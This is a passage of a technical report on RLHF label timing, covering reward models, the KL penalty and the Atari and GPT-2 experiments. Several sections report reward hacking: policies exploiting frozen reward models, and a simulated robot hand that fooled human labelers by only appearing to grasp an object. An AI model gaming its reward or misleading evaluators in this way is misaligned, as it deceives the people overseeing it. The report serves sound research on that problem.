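# From continuous labelling in Atari to batched human feedback for language models

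## Reward models, comparisons and the timing of labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. People say which samples of the system's behaviour they prefer. A neural network learns to predict those preferences, and the system then trains to score well on the network's predictions. Researchers first made the method work at scale on video games and simulated robots. Companies later used it to turn language models, which predict the next piece of a text, into assistants.

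Anyone who trains a model on human feedback has to decide when to collect it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, collected it while the system was still learning. At OpenAI, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, did the same with the language model GPT-2, but recommended collecting labels in large separate batches instead. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made that switch and got much better summaries. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the switch, and the answer depends on a few ideas about how the training works.

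### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained, which takes in an observation and produces an action. In an Atari game, the observation is the last few frames on the screen and the action is a joystick movement. For a language model, the observation is a prompt and the actions are the words or word fragments it writes one after another. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

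Unlike games, tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from Christiano and colleagues, don't come with a score, and a hand-written formula for either would probably reward some behaviour that nobody wanted. A person could score each attempt instead, but reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of attempts. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels for a training run in which their policy wrote two million texts. The *reward model*, a network trained on the labelled samples, scores all the others.

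### Why people compare

In an early version of their system, Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model on human scores out of ten, but they abandoned this approach. Good labelers used the scale differently, so their scores had to be rescaled before they could be combined. Scores also tended to cluster on a few values, such as 7 and 8, so a careless labeler could pass the quality filter with a simple strategy. The worst problem for a system that gathers labels during training was that scores drifted as labelers adjusted their standards to whatever the changing policy was producing.

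In a *comparison*, the labeler sees two or more clips or texts and picks the best. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores. In the robot simulations, comparisons also made better training data than the true numerical scores, probably because the scores varied so much in scale. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that comparisons remain the common practice and that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

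The winner of a comparison may still be wrong, because it only has to be better than the alternatives shown. People also disagree about which option is best. When the researchers on the GPT-2 project picked the best of four texts themselves, any two of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

### From choices to scores

Labelers supply choices, while the policy needs numbers to train on. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and turns two scores into a probability:

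P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

The reward model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two options' scores. If the gap is 0, the model predicts an even split. If it is 1, the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points is used to predict who wins.

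To fit the scores, training minimises the *cross-entropy loss*. For one comparison this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the option the person chose:

loss = −log P(chosen option preferred to rejected option)

If the reward model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeler picks A and 1.31 when the labeler picks B. The slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the surprising label corrects the scores almost three times as strongly. Over thousands of labels, the scores settle roughly where the predicted percentages match what people chose.

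A reward model predicts which of two texts people will prefer from the difference between their scores. Adding ten points to every score would therefore change no prediction, so each team chooses which score counts as zero. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on texts from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0.

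The formula varies with the task. The 2017 version adds up the reward over a clip of one or two seconds, counts a tie as half a vote each way, and assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps any prediction at 95%. The GPT-2 version has four options, so it has four terms in the denominator. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) still uses the plain two-way form to train its reward models.

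### Distribution shift

A reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those that people labelled. Suppose people compare summaries of 20 to 40 words, and the longer ones usually win because they leave less out. A reward model can fit those labels well just by rewarding length. When a policy is trained against it, the summaries grow to 60 words, then to 200, and the scores keep rising, though no labeller ever saw a 200-word summary and most would dislike one. This change in the outputs that a fixed reward model has to score is called *distribution shift*.

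The shift is worse than a random one would be, because the policy is trained toward high scores, including mistakenly high ones. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that their reward models became less reliable as scores rose, which they attributed to a lack of labelled examples in the high range.

Some of the mismatch can exist before training starts, if a different model wrote the labelled texts. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, distinguish this initial shift from the gradual one during training. To check that the initial shift is real, they had GPT-2 assign probabilities to texts by PaLM 2, a later Google model. GPT-2 gave these texts clearly lower probabilities than its own.

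*Overoptimization* is training against a reward model past the point where people's opinion of the output stops improving. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, saw this pattern on all four datasets they tried. Quality, measured by a separate preference model in place of people, rose as the policy moved away from its starting point and then fell.

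### The KL penalty

One defence is to charge the policy for moving. Ziegler and colleagues train it on this modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the text, and r is the reward model's score. The starting model ρ (rho) and the policy π (pi) each assign the text a probability, and β (beta) sets how much to deduct from the score for a difference between them. If the policy has made a summary a thousand times more likely than it was at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is 6.9. With β at 0.03, the setting for summaries of Reddit posts, the deduction is 0.21. With β at 0.1, the setting for news articles, it is 0.69, a noticeable amount when scores have a standard deviation of about 1. People call the deduction a *KL penalty* because the log-ratio, averaged over the policy's own texts, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure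 of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is valid. It also preserves variety, since a policy that puts all its probability on one answer incurs a large penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give the same two reasons. In the GPT-2 experiments on style, labelers judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, while the penalty was meant to keep it coherent and on topic. A policy trained without the penalty on an automatic score for positive sentiment wrote strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and two separate samples for one prompt opened with the same words.

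How tight is the leash? For a given reward, the best possible policy under the penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 0.1, scoring one point above another text multiplies a text's relative odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a flaw in the reward model can still do plenty of damage despite the penalty. The penalty also keeps a good text unlikely if the starting model would almost never write it, unless its score is very high. Asghari and colleagues use a looser version of the penalty that ties the policy to a running average of its own recent weights. This limits sudden changes but lets the policy move far from the starting model over a long run.

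### Three ways to time the labels

The other defence is to collect new labels on the current policy's outputs. *Label latency* is the delay between producing a sample and having a usable human judgment of it. The policy may keep training during this delay.

Arrangements for collecting labels can be classified by how much the policy changes between when a sample is drawn and when its label affects training. A label keeps affecting training for as long as the reward model trained on it is used for scoring, so the relevant gap is the one for the newest labels.

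In **one-off collection**, people label samples from the starting model, the reward model trains on those labelled samples, and the policy then trains to the end without new labels. The gap between the policy's outputs and the labelled samples starts at zero and grows throughout the run.

In **batched collection**, people label a large set of samples, the reward model trains on those labels and is then frozen, and the policy trains against it. The cycle can repeat with samples from the new policy. During each round, the policy's outputs move further from the labelled samples, and the next round's labels narrow that gap. If a project stops after one round of labels on the starting model's samples, it is one-off collection.

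In **continuous collection**, labels arrive while the policy trains, and the reward model updates along the way. The reward model's training data therefore lags behind the policy only by what the policy learns before the labels arrive and the reward model next updates.

Asghari and colleagues measured this in experiments that used a simulator in place of human labelers. Their comparisons come in groups of 64. In the continuous version, the reward model and the policy both update after every group. In the batched version, they wait for 400 groups, or 25,600 comparisons, and then retrain from their starting weights on all the comparisons gathered so far. In the one-off version, every comparison uses texts from the starting policy.

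The number of groups can also fall anywhere between 1 and 400. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 paper on how fresh the training texts need to be, varies the number of training updates between refreshes of the model that writes the samples. The timing of human labels can vary in a similar way. A continuous system becomes more like a batched one when labelers are slow. Shortening the rounds makes a batched system more continuous, but requires more training runs.

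### Conflicting uses of "online" and "offline"

These arrangements have no settled names, and two papers may use the same word to mean opposite things. From here on, this report uses the three terms above for every experiment, even where the original paper uses different ones.

| Work | Where the labels come from | Its own word | Scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | The policy, throughout training | Online | Continuous |
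| Ziegler and colleagues, main summarization runs | The policy, throughout training | Online | Continuous |
| Ziegler and colleagues, comparison runs | The starting model only | Offline | One-off |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Large batches, with retraining in between | Offline; also "batch" | Batched |
| Bai and colleagues | Roughly weekly rounds | Iterated online | Batched |
| Tang and colleagues | One fixed set of comparisons | Online, if the policy writes fresh samples | One-off |
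| Asghari and colleagues, middle version | A new policy every 400 groups | Periodic | Batched |

Later papers have added to the confusion over which work counts as online. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) classifies the 2020 summarization work as "Iterated-RLHF or Online-RLHF", the opposite of that paper's own label. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists the 2017 and 2022 papers as offline, though both describe their data collection as online. Bai and colleagues warned readers that their use of "online" was unconventional, because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to train the old one.

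The term "online" is most misleading about who judges the responses. Guo and colleagues call learning online if the current policy generates the responses and a person, a reward model or another language model judges them immediately. By that definition, training against a frozen reward model is online even if the last human label was collected months earlier. Tang and colleagues compare online and offline methods that use the same fixed set of human comparisons, so any advantage they measure for online methods comes from fresh samples and is not direct evidence about fresh human labels.

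A 2026 textbook, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, offers a more useful distinction for human data, in which offline means that the dataset is collected in advance and online means that more preferences can be collected later. But under this definition, batched and continuous collection both count as online. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar distinction and classifies most existing RLHF systems as offline.

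"Batch" is also ambiguous. Some authors use "batch reinforcement learning" to mean learning from a fixed dataset, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that it can also mean learning in rounds that gather new data. "On-policy" strictly describes data from the latest version of the policy, but Lambert notes that people working with preference data also apply it to samples from the current family of models. This looser usage is largely unavoidable because vendors deliver human comparisons in weekly batches.

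## Continuous labelling in Atari games and simulated robotics

Christiano and colleagues tested their system on tasks that already had a score, but hid the score from the policy. They used seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward or keeping a pendulum upright. The policy had to learn the goal from comparisons alone, and they used the hidden score to check how well it was doing.

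The researchers blacked out the part of the Atari screen that shows the score. They also removed the signals that normally mark a lost life or a fallen robot, because a policy can learn a lot about a task just from when an attempt ends.

### Three processes running at once

The system runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward. The reward comes from the current reward model.
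2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons, and its updated weights go back to the first process.

These processes run at the same time. In some earlier systems, a policy learned only while a person was giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues considered this infeasible for Atari games that need thousands of hours of play, so their policy keeps learning from the reward model when nobody is labelling.

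Rahtz's public reproduction of the system, the code release *learning from human preferences*, shows how clips and labels pass between its processes. The policy adds a clip to the queue only when the queue is empty and otherwise discards it, so the policy never has to stop playing. Labels take more effort to produce than clips, so the program never discards one, even if the labelling interface has to pause until the reward model's process can take it.

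Under this arrangement, a behaviour that earned a high reward an hour ago may earn a low one after new labels come in. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which had already worked on problems with changing rewards and which directly raise the probability of actions that led to more reward. For the robots, they also adjusted a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that the policy would keep exploring as the reward changed.

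### Which clips people compared

Each clip lasted between one and two seconds. In the Atari games, a clip covered 25 of the policy's steps, or about 1.7 seconds of play. The labeller could pick the left clip or the right one, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the system dropped the pair. Contractors received a short description of each task and instructions to judge only what they saw happen. In BeamRider, for example, they were to count shooting an enemy ship as good and getting shot as very bad. Before labelling an Atari game, they played it for five minutes.

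Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues used short clips instead, which let them gather about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time. In early experiments, they found that cutting clips below one or two seconds hardly reduced the time per judgment, because people needed a moment to understand what was going on.

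To decide which pairs to show, the system used an *ensemble* of three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the labels. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and had all three models predict the winner of each. It kept the pairs on which their predictions differed most, since labels for those pairs should be more informative.

This didn't work very well, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In a 2018 follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, an overlapping team from DeepMind and OpenAI, found that it brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates. Rahtz also had more success with random pairs. The benefit of continuous collection in these experiments therefore doesn't seem to depend on choosing pairs cleverly.

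### The falling label rate

An Atari run began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, which acts roughly at random. The reward model trained on these for 200 passes before the policy started learning. Without this pretraining, the policy might have learned bad behaviour from an untrained reward model and never recovered.

After that, labels came in throughout the run, but more and more slowly. After T frames, the labelling rate as a fraction of the initial rate was roughly:

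rate(T) = 5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

This gives half the initial rate at 5 million frames, 5/(5 + 5), and one tenth at 45 million frames, 5/(45 + 5). The system lowered the rate once every 5 million frames, and runs with human labelers followed the schedule only approximately.

The schedule is a compromise between spending labels early, because a policy can't learn much until the reward model is reasonably good, and saving some for later, because a better policy reaches situations that the early one never did. If a run collects 5,000 labels after the first 500, following the smooth formula over 50 million frames, about 1,450 of them arrive in the first 5 million frames and about 200 in the last 5 million.

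The reward model trained on only the most recent 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight. On the same assumptions, the labels from the untrained policy would all have been dropped by about 16 million frames. But later labels arrived so slowly that the oldest label still in use at the end of the run would date from about 8 million frames. So even with continuous collection, the reward model trained on a mixture of old and new behaviour.

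For the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels were for clips of the untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell faster than in the Atari games, in proportion to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000).

### Judgments that took seconds

Contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison, which made it workable to collect labels while the policy trained. An Atari run of 50 million steps lasted about a day, or nearly 580 steps per second. In the four seconds a person might spend on a comparison, the policy took about 2,300 steps, or 0.005% of the run.

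The reward model then processed about one label for every ten steps of the policy, so it could go through its 3,000 labels in 30,000 steps, or just under a minute. With a labeler at the screen, a judgment could start to affect the reward about a minute after the policy had produced the clip. During that minute, the policy would have completed less than 0.1% of its training.

A single person could also barely keep up. By the formula above, a one-day run needs about 870 comparisons an hour at the start, and a person who spends four seconds on each can make 900. The rate falls to about 435 an hour at 5 million frames and to 87 at 45 million, which takes about six minutes of work per hour.

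Christiano and colleagues estimated that the compute for an Atari run cost about $25, and that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the two costs were already similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. People saw at most 0.55% of the run, because 5,500 labels, each comparing two clips of 25 steps, cover at most 275,000 steps.

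The estimate covers one successful run. It leaves out failed runs, researchers' time, and any hours in which a contractor sat waiting for clips.

### Results with human and synthetic labels

The researchers also ran the system with *synthetic labels*, where a program answered each comparison immediately by picking the clip with the higher true score. These runs were easy to repeat, so their results are averages over five runs for the robots and three for the Atari games. Each result with human labels comes from a single run.

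That matters because reinforcement learning results vary widely from run to run, so a small difference between a single human-labelled run and an average of synthetic runs could easily be luck. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz describes rerunning a very simple task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, with settings that had worked before. Only one run in three succeeded.

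On the robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human labels nearly matched those trained on the true score. Human labels were generally between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels clearly outperformed synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions asked labelers to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. For two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short.

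With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward made learning easier by giving credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high score later. A conference reviewer of their paper found this explanation unsatisfying because the synthetic labels contain less information than the score that produced them. But a signal with less information can still be easier to learn from, and the result on Ant also suggests this.

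The Atari games were harder. The human-labelled runs used 5,500 comparisons each. In most games, the results were similar to or slightly worse than those with the same number of synthetic labels, and often about as good as those with 40% fewer. The games differed a lot:

| Game | Synthetic labels, compared with training on the true score | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 labels | No separate finding |
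| Seaquest | Came near in the end, but learned more slowly | No separate finding |
| Qbert | Came near in the end, but learned more slowly | Never got past the first level |
| SpaceInvaders, Breakout | Never matched, but improved substantially | No separate finding |
| Enduro | Had difficulty learning to pass cars | Beat the same algorithm trained on the true score |

Enduro is a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars. A policy that starts out steering at random almost never does this, so the true score gives it nothing to learn from. Human labelers rewarded any progress toward passing a car, so the policy could learn before it managed to pass one. In Qbert, the trouble may have been that clips of under two seconds were too confusing to judge.

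The method was meant for tasks with no score, and the best-known example is a backflip. A researcher taught the one-legged Hopper robot to do repeated backflips and land upright, using about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

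The researchers taught two other behaviours in the same way. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a policy learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them, though changes in the background disrupted this. The researchers, who knew the system well, gave all this feedback themselves, and they had no score to measure the results by.

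### Early signs of strain

Even though each judgment was quick, someone had to be available to label clips while the policy trained. Contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and could start up to ten minutes early or late for the robotics tasks, or up to half an hour for the Atari games. Sometimes the server ran out of clips and showed an error message. Contractors were then supposed to wait a minute and refresh the page, and to message a researcher if no clips appeared for more than a couple of minutes.

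Christiano and colleagues attributed irregular progress on the Hopper task to one contractor departing from the usual labelling schedule.

Christiano and colleagues also suspected that uneven labelling was one reason human labels did worse than synthetic ones in Atari. Suppose a contractor labels 800 pairs in an hour and then nobody labels anything for six hours. At the speed of the Atari runs, those 800 labels cover about 2 million steps of play and the next 12 million steps have none, so the reward model learns nothing about the next stage of the policy's development. The other possible reasons they listed were contractors' mistakes and disagreements between contractors. They did not test the three explanations separately.

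The software was also hard to get right. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes a public version of the system that includes a web page for labelling and has under 1,000 lines of code, not counting the policy's code. But the parts interact in ways that hide mistakes. Rahtz expected to reproduce the system in three months and took eight. One bug took a couple of months to find. The policy and the reward model both take in images from the game, and Rahtz had rescaled the images for only one of them. The reward model's accuracy looked fine throughout, so there was no sign of the cause. Rahtz advised others to avoid papers that need several parts to work together.

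Labelling speed was the main bottleneck in the reproduction too. Teaching a policy to stay level with other cars in Enduro took about two and a half hours, including an hour on the first 500 comparisons. With labels saved from an earlier run, it took half an hour.

### What happened when the labels stopped

It would have been much simpler to collect the labels first and train afterwards, and Christiano and colleagues tested this. They ran a series of experiments that each removed one feature of the system. One of these, "no online queries", used only labels from the beginning of training, which in the terms used here is one-off collection from an untrained policy. The labels were synthetic, so they contained no human error.

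The policies performed badly, sometimes in strange ways. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth, and each scores when the other misses. Some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores. Labels on its clips probably contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about what wins a point. Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift. In their account, the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and a policy that maximises that part can do something quite undesirable.

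In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's own account of the project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) blame the problem on mistakenly high rewards in situations that nobody had labelled. In the Pong example, the policy earned more reward for continuing the rally than for winning or losing the point.

With continuous collection, labelers would soon have seen clips of endless rallies. They would have preferred clips in which the policy scores, and the reward model would have changed accordingly. Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback "in general" has to be collected throughout training rather than fixed in advance. The experiment is good evidence for this when the policy starts untrained, but weaker evidence for the general claim, because labels on random play are about the least informative labels one could collect.

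### Frozen reward models in nine games

Ibarz and colleagues tested a frozen reward model under much more favourable conditions. They first trained a policy and a reward model together, with labels arriving throughout. Then they froze the final reward model from the most successful run and trained a new policy against it from scratch. This reward model had been trained on up to 6,800 labels, covering both skilled and clumsy play.

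Their main training procedure also differed from the 2017 one. It began with recordings of an expert playing the game:

1. The policy learns to imitate the expert.
2. The labeler compares 500 pairs of clips from this policy, and the reward model trains on them.
3. The policy trains for 100,000 steps while the reward model stays fixed.
4. The labeler compares some new clips, and the reward model trains again on all the labels so far.
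5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the policy has trained for 50 million steps, which takes 500 rounds.

Ibarz and colleagues already alternated between training and labelling within a single run. This still counts as continuous collection because the same policy carries on from one round to the next and the labels follow it closely. Synthetic labels arrived after every round, and human labels arrived about every six hours, or every 12 rounds.

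Twelve rounds are 1.2 million steps, or 2.4% of the run. That is 40 times the 30,000 steps that a label might have needed to take effect in the 2017 system. At that interval, a run has about 42 labelling sessions, with an average of 150 comparisons in each. A session takes 12 minutes at the speed Ibarz and colleagues assumed, 750 labels an hour, and is much easier to staff than a continuous stream.

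The table gives the average scores for the main procedure with synthetic labels, the scores for the same learning algorithm trained on the true score, and the outcome with a frozen reward model. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Labels throughout | True score as reward | New policy with a frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | No significant gain |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | No significant gain |
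| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | No significant gain |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | No significant gain |
| Q*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | No significant gain |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | No significant gain |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | Much worse |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | Much worse |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | Much worse |

Training a new policy with a finished reward model did not make learning significantly easier in any of the nine games, even though such a model should guide the policy well from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy found behaviours that the reward model scored highly but the game did not, so the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed.

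Ibarz and colleagues had added these three games because they are hard to explore. The player may have to do many things right before earning any points. Most pairs of clips from Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge therefore show no points on either side and are labelled as ties, so the reward model has little information to learn from. It can also get the timing of a reward slightly wrong, which Ibarz and colleagues thought made exploitation possible in some games.

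The first policy did well with much the same reward model that the second one failed with, partly because the first policy's mistakes had become training data for that model. When labels arrived throughout training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the true score drop as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the score later recovered. Once an exploit became common in the policy's play, it appeared in the clips being labelled, and the new labels corrected the reward model. They found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

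*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that reproduces one of these failures, uses them to argue for giving feedback while the policy trains. It also warns that supplying feedback in time "could be prohibitively expensive" unless the system can help determine when it needs it.

### Why a new policy fails where the old one succeeded

*FLoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting robots' reward functions, points out that several reward functions can fit the same set of comparisons. They agree on the labelled clips but may disagree everywhere else. A new, randomly initialised policy takes its own route through the task and can reach situations where the labels don't determine the reward.

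In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) kept the number of synthetic labels fixed and varied how long the policy trained between requests for labels. They used a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, and the total training time ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they ran the whole process ten times and trained five new policies on each resulting reward model.

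More training between labels made the original policy better and the new policies worse. With 8 million steps, the original policy spent most of its time running well, so nearly all the labelled clips showed good running. With 1 million, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the 8-million-step run had too few examples of the transition from bad to good, and so was poor at training an untrained policy. They did not find a significant effect in much simpler environments.

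They conclude that if continuous collection produces a reward model that works only for the policy trained alongside it, the system has learned a good policy but has not really learned what people want. The reward model was a temporary aid in training that policy. That may be fine for someone who needs only the policy, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the reward model with a larger network or a better algorithm.

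Their results also show that the design of the reward model matters. In a small environment with two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in one of them, a single reward model sometimes gave very high scores to places in the other room that the first policy had rarely visited. Some new policies went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, because the models rarely made the same large mistake in the same place. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model, so an ensemble might have made their frozen models harder to exploit.

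### Errors that fresh labels did not fix

New labels can close a loophole only if people recognise it. OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More labels from the same people would have rewarded the trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

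People can also reward the wrong behaviour when they see clearly what the agent is doing. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors working for Ibarz and colleagues prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers punished deaths, which don't reduce the game score, and the policy became passive. In all three games, human labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones, even though people kept providing them throughout the run.

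Ordinary labelling mistakes did less damage. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong, and when Ibarz and colleagues added errors at that rate to synthetic labels, performance fell little in most games, except Montezuma's Revenge. Human labels also arrived 12 times less often than synthetic ones, and nobody tested synthetic labels on the slower schedule to see whether the delay mattered.

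### What these tests leave open for a pretrained policy

A language model has already learned to write fluent text from a huge amount of human writing before anyone collects a comparison. Labels on its first samples therefore compare one readable text with another, and they provide much more information about what people want than labels comparing the random movements of a paddle.

The KL penalty can also hold the language model near its starting point, which makes sense only if the starting model is worth staying close to. In the 2017 experiments, such a penalty would have held the Pong player near random play. The algorithm for the robots limited how far the policy could move in a single update, but many small updates can still add up to a completely different policy. These experiments therefore tested frozen reward models without the main protection that language models have against drifting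 away from the labelled samples.

The imitation stage used by Ibarz and colleagues comes closer. Their policy first learned to imitate an expert's play, and part of its later training still favoured the expert's actions in the recorded situations. But it had no general penalty for departing from its starting behaviour. The failures with frozen reward models also came from policies trained from scratch. A language model trained against a frozen reward model usually starts as the model that wrote the labelled texts, or a close relative of it. The particular problem that McKinney and colleagues found, poor guidance for an untrained policy, should therefore matter less.

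Overoptimization remains a problem, since a good starting point only affects how soon the policy exploits errors in a fixed reward model. How long a language model can safely train before it needs new labels is a matter of degree, but the Atari experiments compared only the extremes. Christiano and colleagues collected labels either all at the beginning or throughout the run. Ibarz and colleagues either kept updating the reward model or froze it throughout the training of a new policy. Neither team tried four or five large rounds of labels separated by long stretches of training.

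## The continuous loop applied to GPT-2

Ziegler and colleagues applied the continuous loop, previously used for games, to text. Their policy was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained to predict text from web pages. In two style tasks, the policy continued excerpts from books, and labelers looked for happy continuations in one task and vividly descriptive ones in the other. In two summarization tasks, it summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

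The researchers initially believed continuous collection would be crucial and designed their system around it. They also trained some policies on one-off labels for comparison. Fresh labels made no visible difference to style but seem to have improved the summaries, though that result is based on very few training runs.

### From game clips to whole texts

The GPT-2 experiments used the same loop as Atari, including the falling rate of labels, but the samples were different. Atari labelers judged short clips without seeing what came before, while GPT-2 labelers read the prompt and judged the whole text. A style continuation had up to 24 *tokens* (words or word fragments) and followed an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens. A summary had up to 75 tokens, for a post or article of up to 500. To avoid showing labelers texts that broke off mid-sentence, the system showed them only continuations with a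 full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens, and cut the text there. Summaries needed a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens. During training, a text without such a stopping point received a fixed score of −1.

The reward model gives the whole text one score, whereas the Atari version gave every step of play its own reward. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes Hugging Face's reproduction of the system from OpenAI's released code, reports that the network produces a number at every token but the code uses only the last one. The code applies the KL penalty at every token, so the only signal the policy gets before the end of a text is how far it has diverged from the starting model.

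A language model's behavior also affects its future inputs less than a game player's does. A Pong policy that learns to prolong rallies produces screens that nobody has labelled. A summarizer's prompts come from a fixed dataset, so it keeps getting the same kind of Reddit post whatever it learns, and only its summaries change. This alone should make distribution shift milder than in Atari.

### Choosing among four texts

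Labelers picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two, so that each reading of a long article paid for more judgments. For a prompt x and four texts y₀ to y₃, of which the labeler chooses y_b, the loss is:

loss = −log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))]

The published loss formula lacks a minus sign, and training with it as written would lower the chosen text's score. If the reward model scores all four texts equally, each has a 25% predicted chance of being chosen and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen text scores one point above three equal rivals, its predicted chance rises to 48% and the loss falls to 0.74. Each choice shows that the labeller preferred one text to the other three, but not how the labeller would rank those three.

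The reward model starts as a copy of the original GPT-2 with a new, random output layer, because judging text requires understanding language. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to save computation by using one network as both policy and reward model, but this never worked. There were at least 33 training texts for every label, and the network could do both tasks well only by making so many passes over the labels that it overfitted. The researchers also used a single reward model, whereas the Atari system averaged three, and they did not try to select the most informative texts for labelling.

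### A penalty with a target

The KL penalty was the biggest addition to the 2017 design. In the style tasks, its strength β changed during training. Two runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. The researchers therefore chose a target distance and let β adjust after each batch of texts:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

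new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

The target was 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for happy writing. At 6 nats, a typical text by the policy is about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times as likely.

Suppose the target is 6 and the policy has drifted to 9. The error is 50%, which the formula caps at 20%, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stays at 9, β doubles after 35 batches. A style run has about 1,950 batches of 1,024 texts, which leaves plenty of time for the controller to pull the policy back.

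The summarization runs that people compared had no such target. They used a fixed β, so how far the policy ended up moving depended on how much reward it could gain by doing so.

### The label schedule

Before the policy writes text number n, the system must have at least this many labels:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × [1 − (1 − n/Nπ)²]

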